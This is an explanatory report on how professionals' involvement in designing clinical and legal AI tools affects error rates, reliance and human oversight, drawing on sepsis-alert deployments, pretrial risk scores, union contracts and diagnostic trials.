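# Clinicians and lawyers in the design of AI tools: effects on errors, trust and oversight

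## What it means for professionals to shape an AI tool

Hospitals use AI software to warn nurses that a patient may be deteriorating, to read scans and to draft clinical notes. Law firms use it to sort documents and draft text, and some courts consult computed risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. An institution that adopts such a tool must decide what it looks for, how often it interrupts people, and what happens when a professional disagrees with it. Management or the vendor can make these decisions and tell staff to use the result, or the doctors, nurses, lawyers or judges who will work with the tool can help make them. Many people expect their involvement to bring fewer errors, better-placed trust and better detection of the AI's mistakes. Testing that expectation requires some agreement on what counts as involvement and what counts as an improvement.

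### Who decides

Codesign here means that the professionals who will use a tool share in decisions about how it is built, configured or used. In consultation, professionals give their views or test a prototype, and somebody else decides. In top-down deployment, management or a vendor chooses and configures the tool and tells professionals to use it. The category depends mainly on who decides, and little on the number of meetings. Nurses can take part in codesign in a single meeting by setting a tool's alert threshold, while a law firm that holds ten workshops is still only consulting its lawyers if the vendor decides afterwards which suggestions to adopt.

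In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) drew a finer scale from older work on participation in design and politics. The lowest level is consulting people, for instance by having them rank options. Including them means letting them deliberate about options the organiser has already fixed. Collaborating means creating candidate designs together, from which somebody then selects. At the highest level, participants own the project and help decide the procedure as well as the outcome. Top-down deployment falls below this scale. Codesign begins within collaboration, at the point where the professionals' choice binds the people who build or install the tool.

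Most projects stay near the low end. Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research projects in health care, education and public services that reported using participatory methods. All 80 let people shape the user interface, but only 8 took their input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) is a legal example of consultation alone. Researchers interviewed 17 people, most of them current or former public defenders, about adopting AI. Such interviews can influence a later product, but they don't give lawyers a vote on it.

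A single project can fall at several points on the scale. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in 2018. It is clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient) for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians proposed the project and set the medical criteria, while data scientists and statisticians developed the model. The same tool can also be codesigned for one profession and top-down for another. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians took part in nearly all of the 37 studies they reviewed and nurses in fewer, and that researchers used labels such as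 "codesign" inconsistently. It is therefore safer to ask who decided what than whether a tool "was codesigned".

Configuration and active deployment are distinct from codesign. Configuration covers the settings an institution can change without a new model, such as prompts, alert thresholds, triggers and display. Active deployment is an organised effort after launch to get people to use a tool well, through coaching, feedback and peer champions. It can happen whether or not professionals helped to design the tool.

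### What there is to shape

The first decision in designing a tool is which problem it should address. When Duke's clinicians proposed their project in 2015, earlier alert systems there had worn staff out without improving outcomes, and clinical leaders had noticed that patients often missed the follow-up treatment steps due at three and six hours. The tool therefore came to track treatment as well as predict sepsis. In law, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, studied the TREC Legal Track, a research programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted from 2006 to 2011. Computer scientists and litigators tested ways to automate the search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Although the programme was a computing venue, practising lawyers largely determined the goals of the evaluation.

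Professionals can also shape a tool by choosing its training labels, the answers marked on the examples a model learns from. These labels determine what the model treats as correct. At Duke, a group of clinicians decided which measurements, within which time windows, would count as sepsis. In technology-assisted review, lawyers decide which documents in a sample are relevant to a lawsuit, and software learns from those labels to identify relevant documents.

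Tools based on large language models, which write text in response to instructions, are easier to shape because professionals can change their standing instructions, or prompts. A clinic could instruct a note-drafting tool to leave a field blank when nobody dictated a finding. The L Suite, a network for in-house lawyers, encourages legal departments to fit prompts to their own playbooks and risk tolerance instead of relying on vendor defaults. This advice comes from practitioners rather than research.

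Somebody has to set the threshold at which a risk model's score leads to action. Sendak and colleagues report that clinical leaders at Duke prioritised positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. This generally favours a higher threshold, which means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. American courts face a similar decision with the Public Safety Assessment, a score (much simpler than most AI) for the likelihood that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from a US initiative on pretrial policy, advises local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials to decide together which scores lead to which level of release. They will not know at first how often local people with a given score return to court, so APPR also advises them to adjust the matrix once they have results.

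An alert can be accurate and still come too late to be useful. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that automated sepsis alerts at Mott Children's Hospital went off more than twice as often as desirable, and often after the bedside clinicians had already identified severe sepsis. Such alerts risk causing alert fatigue, in which clinicians start ignoring warnings after too many irrelevant ones. Timing also depends on who receives the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that the developers of COMPOSER, a sepsis model for emergency departments, sent alerts to nurses, who decided whether to involve a physician. Nurses open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician with 15 or 20 patients may never open the chart in which the alert appears. A law firm has a similar choice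 with a citation checker, which could interrupt a lawyer at every paragraph or run once before filing.

Institutions also need rules for overrides, when a professional decides not to follow the tool's advice. For COMPOSER, staff from several disciplines helped devise a standard set of responses to the alert, and nurses dismissed only 5.9% of alerts over five months. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the COMPOSER study, reasonably treats this figure as a sign of buy-in, but judging whether the nurses dismissed the right alerts would require knowing which ones were false. For courts, APPR recommends limiting the kinds of case in which a judge departs from the grid, so that departures don't become the norm. It also suggests extra guidance for cases that the score handles badly, such as a first-time defendant who has a very low score but is charged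 with serious violence.

Professionals can continue to shape a tool after launch by monitoring it. COMPOSER's team tracked data quality and performance and retrained the model if performance fell below set limits. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial*, a US government guide, treats a high override rate as a sign that practitioners disagree with the grid, in which case officials should rebuild consensus or change the grid. But the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* says that judges who doubt a tool override it more, and accuracy falls. The number of overrides alone therefore doesn't show whether judges are correcting a bad tool or making the results of a good one worse.

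The last power, and probably the rarest, is to refuse a tool or withdraw it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts of a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of health records software, after nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases and found that daily alerts had risen 43% while the number of patients had fallen 35%. The nurses prompted the pause, but the university ordered it, so it counts as consultation on the scale above, though the response was quick. Judges in Ohio hold the power more directly. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio, the state's rule does not require courts to use a pretrial risk tool, but judges may adopt one locally. Employees rarely have that freedom. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union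 workers are winning* (2026) describes union contracts as one of the stronger checks on AI at work, but nearly 90% of US workers lack union representation. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants rule out AI as the solution.

### What would count as better

The error rate is the share of cases in which the result is wrong after the professional has acted. To measure it, researchers need a standard independent of both the tool and its user, such as expert review of patient charts or a second reading by senior lawyers.

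Trust is a user's belief that a tool is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, studied graphic designers at a Japanese advertising company who had to work with an AI that scores their designs. People who must use a tool can rely on it even if they distrust it. People can also give a tool high trust scores merely because it tends to agree with them. This is one reason why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

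Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. The simplest measure is the rate of each, but it credits the tool with influence it may not have had, since a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis was not relying on anything. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and then allow a change. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives two rates for the cases in which the advice conflicts with that first answer:

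- relative AI reliance: where the advice was better than the user's answer, the share of cases in which the user followed it;
- relative self-reliance: where the advice was no better, the share in which the user did not follow it.

Asking for a first answer changes the task, and may make people more careful than they would be on a ward. A bigger problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly lay people or paid online workers.

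Oversight quality depends on how many of the AI's errors professionals catch and how many of their overrides are right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override an output or stop the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that an auditor could confirm that there is a stop button and a training course without learning whether anyone catches mistakes. To learn that, researchers need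 to run a test in which people monitor the system for a while, and count the errors they detect and the overrides they get right.

### Two teams with the same tool

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Team A accepts 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Team B accepts 98% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. In this example, rejecting right advice always causes an error, and rejecting wrong advice always avoids one.

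| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (of 900) | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | 30 | 90 |
| Final errors | 210 | 108 |
| AI errors caught (of 100) | 70 | 10 |
| All overrides | 250 | 28 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 28% | about 36% |

Team B makes about half as many errors as Team A. In a trial that counted only errors, its way of working would show a relative risk reduction (the fall in the error rate as a share of the comparison group's rate) of 49%. Yet Team B lets through 90 of the AI's 100 mistakes, while Team A lets through only 30. Team A is therefore better at one part of oversight, catching mistakes, but Team B is better at the other, because a larger share of its few overrides are right. The table doesn't measure either team's trust in the tool. Team B might trust it, or might be short of time. The AI on its own would have made 100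 errors, so Team B makes the results slightly worse and Team A makes them much worse.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, draw on signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, meaning how well people can tell an error from a sound output, from response bias, meaning how readily they report one. The standard index of sensitivity converts the share of wrong advice rejected and the share of right advice rejected into scores on a normal curve and subtracts the second score from the first. Team A scores 1.37 and Team B 0.77, so Team A is better at telling good advice from bad. It still makes more errors because it too readily rejects advice from a tool that is right nine times in ten.

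The ranking reverses with a weaker tool. If the AI were wrong in 300 cases and each team kept its habits, Team A would make 230 errors and Team B 284. The teams make equal numbers of errors when the AI is wrong about 23% of the time. With the original tool, they do equal harm if accepting a piece of wrong advice is 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a piece of right advice. That ratio is plausible when the advice is to send a patient home.

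Thus one of errors, trust and oversight quality can improve while another gets worse, so a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in another. If codesign turned a team like A into a team like B, the hospital would have fewer errors but weaker oversight.

The arithmetic holds strictly only for yes-or-no advice with a known right answer, where rejecting one option means choosing the other. A doctor who rightly rejects one of several possible diagnoses may settle on another wrong one, so catching the AI's error doesn't always prevent a misdiagnosis. A lawyer who discards a sound draft clause may write one that is just as good. If half of all rejections of right advice were harmless in this way, Team A's errors would fall from 210 to 120 and Team B's from 108 to 99, closing most of the gap between them.

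## The case for involving clinicians and lawyers

Advocates of involving clinicians and lawyers in designing AI tools usually give two reasons to expect fewer errors. Professionals know things about their work that developers don't, so a tool they help design should give better advice. People who helped design a tool should also understand it better and be more willing to use it. Advocates often treat these as one reason, but only professionals' knowledge can make the tool itself more accurate.

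A little arithmetic separates the two. Suppose professionals use a tool in a share *u* of *N* cases. In a share *c* of those cases it leads them to correct a mistake, and in a share *i* it leads them into a new one. The number of errors averted is then

*N* × *u* × (*c* − *i*).

Clinicians' and lawyers' knowledge should help a tool correct more errors or introduce fewer, while their commitment to it should increase its use. Suppose a tool corrects an error in 8% of the cases where it is used and introduces one in 2%. If its use rises from 30% to 60% of 1,000 cases, the net number of errors averted rises from 18 to 36, though the number of new errors also doubles, from 6 to 12. If the tool instead corrected errors in 2% of those cases and introduced them in 8%, the same increase in use would double the net harm.

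### What professionals know

Duke University Hospital, where Sepsis Watch was developed, also launched a tool that failed within three weeks. *AI on the Front Lines* (Kellogg, Sendak and Balu, 2022) describes how leaders of the intensive care unit wanted to stop admitting patients with a type of heart attack that did not require intensive care. Cardiologists, data scientists and project managers spent a year building a tool to help emergency room clinicians identify these patients. The emergency clinicians objected to entering data into a separate system, and they resented advice from people who, in their view, knew little about emergency work. The tool created extra work for them, while the benefits went to the intensive care unit. Cardiologists had helped to build the tool, but the emergency clinicians who were meant to use it had not. In their wider study of such tools, Kellogg and colleagues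 often found a mismatch between what a project's sponsors needed and what its users cared about.

Clinicians' and lawyers' knowledge can reduce errors only if it includes a fact that is missing from the developers' data. The developers must learn of it while they can still change the design, and must then alter a label, a threshold or a trigger because of it. The tool should then give fewer wrong or useless prompts, and the useful ones should reach someone who can still act on them.

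Some of these facts concern the data. In six of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, clinicians helped identify the variables on which developers trained the model. In others they warned about incomplete records, wrong entries and faulty coding. For example, a developer may see a pulse recorded at nine o'clock, while a nurse knows that staff on the ward enter all their readings at the end of a round. Other facts concern which tests are available. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that Penda, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, found its AI tool raising alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

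Professionals also know when a decision can still be changed and who can change it. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that clinicians chose to start Sepsis Watch in the emergency department. In local records, over 40% of sepsis cases emerged there, and sepsis set in about two hours after admission on average. After launch, feedback from front-line staff helped fix a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved. The nurse monitoring the tool had been phoning the charge nurse responsible for intake, who was supposed to pass the message on. Sendak and colleagues had the monitoring nurse phone the bedside nurse directly instead, to make sure that patients received treatments a doctor had already ordered.

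Finally, professionals can judge which errors matter most. An earlier sepsis pop-up at Duke had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians therefore proposed that a nurse screen the alerts and phone the doctor. They also reviewed patient charts over several rounds to settle the threshold for calling a patient high-risk. At that threshold, only 20% of the flags were correct. Staff would probably have dismissed most of these alerts too if they had popped up on every doctor's screen, but when a nurse filters them, a false alarm leads to little more than a phone call. Litigators make a similar judgement when they review documents, because giving the other side one privileged document, such as a confidential letter between lawyer and client, can do more damage than handing over a hundred irrelevant ones.

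If this account is right, a codesigned tool should help colleagues who took no part in designing it, because the improvement is in the tool. It should mainly reduce errors that depend on local facts, and some of the benefit should disappear when another hospital copies the settings unchanged. Researchers could test this by giving one group of staff a model in its default configuration and another group the same model in its codesigned configuration, using only staff who had helped design neither.

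The Duke accounts include no such comparison, because no version of Sepsis Watch was designed without clinicians. Most of the people who wrote the accounts had also built the tool. *Enhancing the Value to Users of Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Singer, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) draws on 37 interviews about two tools in one health system. It describes repeated exchanges between developers and users, with changes to both the software and the users' work, and advises managers to keep asking for feedback on both. Such interviews can show how knowledge gets into a tool, but not how many errors that knowledge prevents. Evans (2026) supports including health professionals in the development of decision support, but concludes that researchers still need to understand better how these professionals' insight might make the tools more trustworthy.

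### Why a say might increase use

An AI tool's good advice prevents errors only if people act on it. According to the commitment argument, professionals who helped design a tool know what it is for, feel some responsibility for it and vouch for it to colleagues, so more people read its alerts and act on the correct ones.

Sepsis Watch is again the best-described example. Its first four users were clinical experts who had helped to design it. They used it during a three-month silent period before launch, learned how it behaved, and were then better able to train others. The team also worked with clinicians on a one-page sheet, modelled on a drug label, that set out the tool's purpose and warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. The team did not try to explain how the model reached a particular score. It focused on helping staff understand when to use the tool,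 which is probably what matters most to a busy nurse.

Some of this benefit may not require codesign. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reports that front-line staff were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them about it. A trusted colleague could offer the same reassurance about a tool that management had chosen alone, which would be closer to active deployment than to codesign.

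If the commitment argument is right, people who took part in design should use the tool more than colleagues who have an identical one, and use should decline as they leave and new staff replace them. The effect might appear even when developers ignored most of what professionals told them, provided that the professionals felt heard. That would be awkward for supporters of codesign, because Rambach and colleagues note that organisers can use participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. Older research on workplace software is compatible with the commitment argument. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, a meta-analysis by He and King (2008), found that participation had stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

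Researchers are now testing commitment more directly. MIT Sloan's *The AI Work Redesign Playbook* describes a project with UMass Memorial Health, a Massachusetts hospital group, and a union that represents many of its workers. The team will involve medical coders, respiratory technicians and other staff in developing and deploying AI. It expects their involvement to lead to more complete implementation, better AI skills and less overload, burnout and turnover. Its stated hypotheses do not include a reduction in errors, so the project could confirm them all without showing whether involving staff reduces errors.

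Greater use can also make things worse. Sendak and colleagues think that staff at Duke may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot, before they adjusted. A clinician who helped choose the threshold could be the first to notice when it is wrong, or could be reluctant to admit it.

### Authority for those who answer for mistakes

Another argument for codesign is fairness. Professional boards and courts can hold a nurse, doctor or lawyer responsible for a decision even if software suggested it. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Those who answer for a tool's mistakes should therefore have authority over the tool, or someone else should be liable. This argument would hold even if trials found that codesign had no effect on errors.

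The case for involving clinicians and lawyers partly resembles the case for participatory design, a tradition that grew out of work with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. Its founders wanted workers to help shape the technology that was changing their jobs, partly because workers understood those jobs and partly because the founders thought it democratic. Clinicians and lawyers have a further claim, based on liability, that most workers affected by new technology don't have.

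Nurses in California have pressed this claim hardest. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, a press release from the largest US nurses' union, the president of its California affiliate, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and points out that the state trusts them with a licence. The union sponsored two bills, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) sets out the difference:

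- AB 1979, which he signed, obliges health facilities, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI decision support informs care.
- AB 2575, which he vetoed, would have banned retaliation against workers for relying on such a system or declining to. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a professional's failure to override the system was what really caused the harm.

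Newsom thought the vetoed bill's standard of proof was impractical and said the labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. From January 2027, Californian employers must make sure that clinicians use their own judgement, but clinicians won't have the bill's extra protection when that judgement goes against the software.

Both bills concerned the use of a tool, not its design, and the liability argument supports a right to override a tool more directly than a right to help design it. A surgeon is responsible for an operation without having designed the scalpel, but can usually ask for a different one. A nurse can't replace the warning system the hospital bought. A right to override is also little use if alerts arrive too fast for anyone to consider each one. A better objection to the liability argument is that hospitals and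 vendors can be sued too, so the same reasoning gives them a claim to authority.

Lawyers can make the same argument, since a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whatever software drafted it. Bar associations have written mainly about that duty, and much less about a right to help design the tools. Partners in a law firm may not need such a right, because they own the firm and can choose its software, but employed associates and public defenders are more like the nurse in this respect.

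### What professional bodies and unions ask for

The American Medical Association told a US Senate committee that physicians should be "full partners at every stage of the AI lifecycle". This would be codesign if physicians also had a binding vote. The association's *Why doctors should be at the heart of AI clinical workflows* reports that 70% of physicians want to be involved from design through to integration, though this doesn't show that their involvement works. In *4 ways the AMA will help physicians drive the future*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, makes a claim mostly about uptake, arguing that hospitals will never fully implement even the best tools if the people behind them don't understand clinical workflow.

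The American Nurses Association published the findings of an expert meeting in 2026 that called for nurse-led guardrails. The risks it listed include unclear liability and the erosion of professional judgement through overreliance on AI. Helping to design a tool could make nurses more committed to it, and that commitment could make overreliance worse. Nurses who want both a say in design and less overreliance therefore also need their knowledge to make the tools better.

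National Nurses United wants local unions to bargain before deployment over whether a hospital introduces a technology, as well as how, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*. Many other unions ask to be involved in deployment but don't oppose the technology, Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. The nurses' union doesn't rule out useful AI, but it would rather hospitals hired more nurses. Hsu (2026) reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the union has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate, but not to give up the systems altogether.

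Recent contracts give workers varying amounts of power. A 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care company, and an alliance of unions representing 62,000 workers gives them input at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. A small senior task force still sets the company's overall AI strategy, while thousands of front-line teams look for problems that AI could solve. Some 2,200 Kaiser mental health clinicians ratified a weaker arrangement in November 2026. Management must give them advance notice of AI changes and hear advice from a group their union appoints, according to Head Topics' *Kaiser mental health clinicians in California ratify labor contract*. The union can bargain over the effects if management goes ahead. Under this report's definitions, this is consultation with some bargaining power. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital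 won AI guardrails in a new contract at about the same time, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

Unions negotiate over jobs as well as errors, and the Kaiser mental health contract also bars layoffs until late 2029. Their claims about safety may still be right, but a contract can benefit union members without making any tool more accurate.

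### How better models change the case

Much of the experience behind these arguments comes from models that are now old. Sepsis Watch launched in 2018, and Penda's tool ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Even so, OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that model performance was no longer the limiting factor in such tools. If that is right, professionals' general medical knowledge now adds less to the design, and general legal knowledge should in time add less too. But their commitment becomes more valuable, because each extra use of the tool prevents more errors as *c* − *i* rises.

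Local knowledge should stay useful for longer. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, that searches clinical notes for harmful side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The team put less than 20% of its effort into prompts and model development, and over 80% into implementation. It first planned to analyse notes in real time, but switched to daily runs after taking into account that staff had 96 hours to register a patient in the research biobank. It also spent about six months preparing a set of notes for testing the system, which two annotators labelled, with oncologists settling disagreements. Because the underlying models were updated monthly, the team then had to keep validating the system.

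Not all of the 80% needs codesign, because much of it was data engineering, security and governance, which specialists can do without input from ward staff. Better models may also detect some local facts without being told. A model with access to Penda's records could detect that hardly any child has a blood pressure reading. Facts that nobody writes down, such as which nurse actually passes on a message, would be harder for it to detect. How many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis is partly a question of values, which a more accurate model doesn't settle.

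Professionals want the authority to override AI tools, but as models improve, a larger share of overrides will also be wrong if professionals keep rejecting advice at the same rates. In the earlier example, Team A rejected 20% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. When the AI erred in 100 of 1,000 cases, 28% of the team's overrides were right. If the AI erred in only 20 cases and the team kept its habits, it would catch 14 errors but reject 196 pieces of right advice, and only about 7% of its overrides would be right. A nurse who answers for the remaining mistakes may still want the power to override, but would need to use it much more selectively.

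## The case for central design, and doubts about participation

Two groups of critics doubt that giving clinicians and lawyers a say in the design of AI tools will reduce errors. Supporters of central design think that these professionals' choices matter a great deal and will often make a well-tested tool worse, while sceptics of participation think that professionals rarely get to choose anything important. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because professionals can't make a tool worse if their participation changes nothing.

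### One configuration for everyone

A trial to detect whether a tool cuts an error rate from 10% to 8% needs about 3,200 cases in each arm by the usual statistical standards. A vendor with one configuration can run that trial once for all its customers. If staff at 100 hospitals choose their own thresholds, prompts and triggers, there are in effect 100 tools, and nobody has tested most of them. Five settings with three options each allow 243 combinations.

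A single configuration is also easier to monitor. Suppose the tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 cases. A hospital with 500 cases a month would see the mistake about every 20 months, and might well attribute it to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals with identical settings would together see it about five times a month. The vendor could then correct it everywhere at once, whereas hospitals with their own settings would each have to check that the correction worked with those settings.

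Somebody also has to keep the tool up to date. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason. Medical risk scores also become ineffective within years, but they may stay the same for decades. A small hospital or law firm is unlikely to employ anyone who can update its tools.

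Advocates of codesign can reply that a validated configuration may work differently from one hospital to another because patients, records and staffing differ, and some vendors' warning systems have failed at particular hospitals for such reasons. They can also accept much of the case for central design. A vendor could test a range of thresholds in advance and let nurses choose within it, or give a national panel of nurses a binding vote on a single configuration for all hospitals. Such a panel would combine codesign with central design, but it would still miss facts about particular wards. The remaining disagreement is therefore over untested local changes.

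### Statistical against clinical prediction

The claim that professionals' adjustments lower accuracy is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information informally, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on past cases combines the same information.

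Meehl's earliest example came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, giving one point for each favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared a cut-off of ten points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Where the rule classed men as unlikely to violate parole, it was right for 86% of them, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Where it classed men as likely to violate parole, it was right for 51%, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule classified everyone.

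Most later studies had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that statistical and other formal rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the rule was clearly better in 46% of the 136 comparisons, the two methods were roughly equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

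Recht argues that this result follows almost from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that *n*ₓ of *N* patients have identical recorded data *x*, and that a share *q*ₓ of them deteriorate. A forecaster who sees only those data must give all of them the same probability, *p*ₓ. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the penalty for forecasting *p* when a patient deteriorates, and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty when the patient does not, the average penalty is

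Σ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ × *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)],

summed over all the groups. The best forecast for each group depends only on *q*ₓ and the penalty. With a common penalty, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is *q*ₓ itself.

For example, if 30 of 100 patients with identical records deteriorate, a rule that forecasts 30% for everyone has an average penalty of 0.21. Suppose a doctor follows hunches and forecasts 50% for half of the patients and 10% for the other half. If the hunches are no better than chance, the doctor's average penalty is 0.25, which is worse than the rule's. If the two halves do deteriorate at rates of 50% and 10%, it is 0.17. The doctor can therefore beat a well-made rule only by knowing something that the record leaves out.

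Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such exceptions. But he insisted on counting how often they are right when they call a case an exception, and on ignoring the clinicians if the rule does better.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined bail decisions in a US city where judges could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

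Other evidence from courts is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial that compared bail decisions made with and without a risk assessment. The assessment did not make the decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges and courts vary, so these findings may all be correct, but they don't support a general rule that judges should defer to algorithms.

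The best reply from advocates of codesign is that all this evidence concerns professionals who make or change predictions in individual cases, whereas codesign changes the rule that produces the predictions. If developers build in an allowance for readings that nurses enter late, the model will apply it every time, without anyone having to remember. Meehl's argument is, if anything, a reason to put professionals' knowledge into the formula instead of relying on overrides. Somebody must also choose the penalty *S*, for instance by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, and Recht shows that this choice determines the best decision. Clinicians have a good claim to help make that choice, although patients do too.

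This reply is only partly convincing. A committee that lowers an alert threshold after two memorable deaths is also relying on informal judgement, and any mistake it makes will affect every patient. None of the studies of prediction tested whether professionals are better at choosing settings than at overriding advice.

### AI alone against professionals with AI

Meehl confined his claim to questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine could read. Language models have extended it to more questions, since they can read clinical notes and suggest a diagnosis without a list to choose from. Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial made it widely known that doctors can gain little from using a model that outscores them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the trial gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%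 and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it.

More recent trials have found a larger benefit for doctors, but AI alone still often scores higher. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on complex written cases. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of answers from participants without AI, 57.5% from those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and 77.1% from GPT-5 alone. When participants were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, so the main problem in this trial was underreliance on the AI. Before they saw any suggestions, participants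 in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the group without AI, perhaps because they made less effort knowing that help was coming.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, most of them outside medicine. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), had found that combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. As models improve, combining them should do harm on more tasks.

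Supporters of central design can conclude that accuracy is likely to fall at every step where a professional may alter the result. They can cite evidence even on local knowledge. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared models with clinicians in Kenya, and the best model also scored highest on sensitivity to regional, cultural and resource-specific factors. But the comparison used cases that somebody had already written down, so it did not test the step at which local facts usually get lost.

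The same objection applies to most trials with written cases. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their trial gave participants tidy information about a single diagnosis, unlike real records. They also cite a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues, in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* describes a randomised trial in which neurologists wrote up tests of nerves and muscles. The AI alone did substantially worse than the neurologists, and neurologists who used it did no better than those who worked without it. The investigators attributed this to weak AI and an interface that did not suit physicians' needs.

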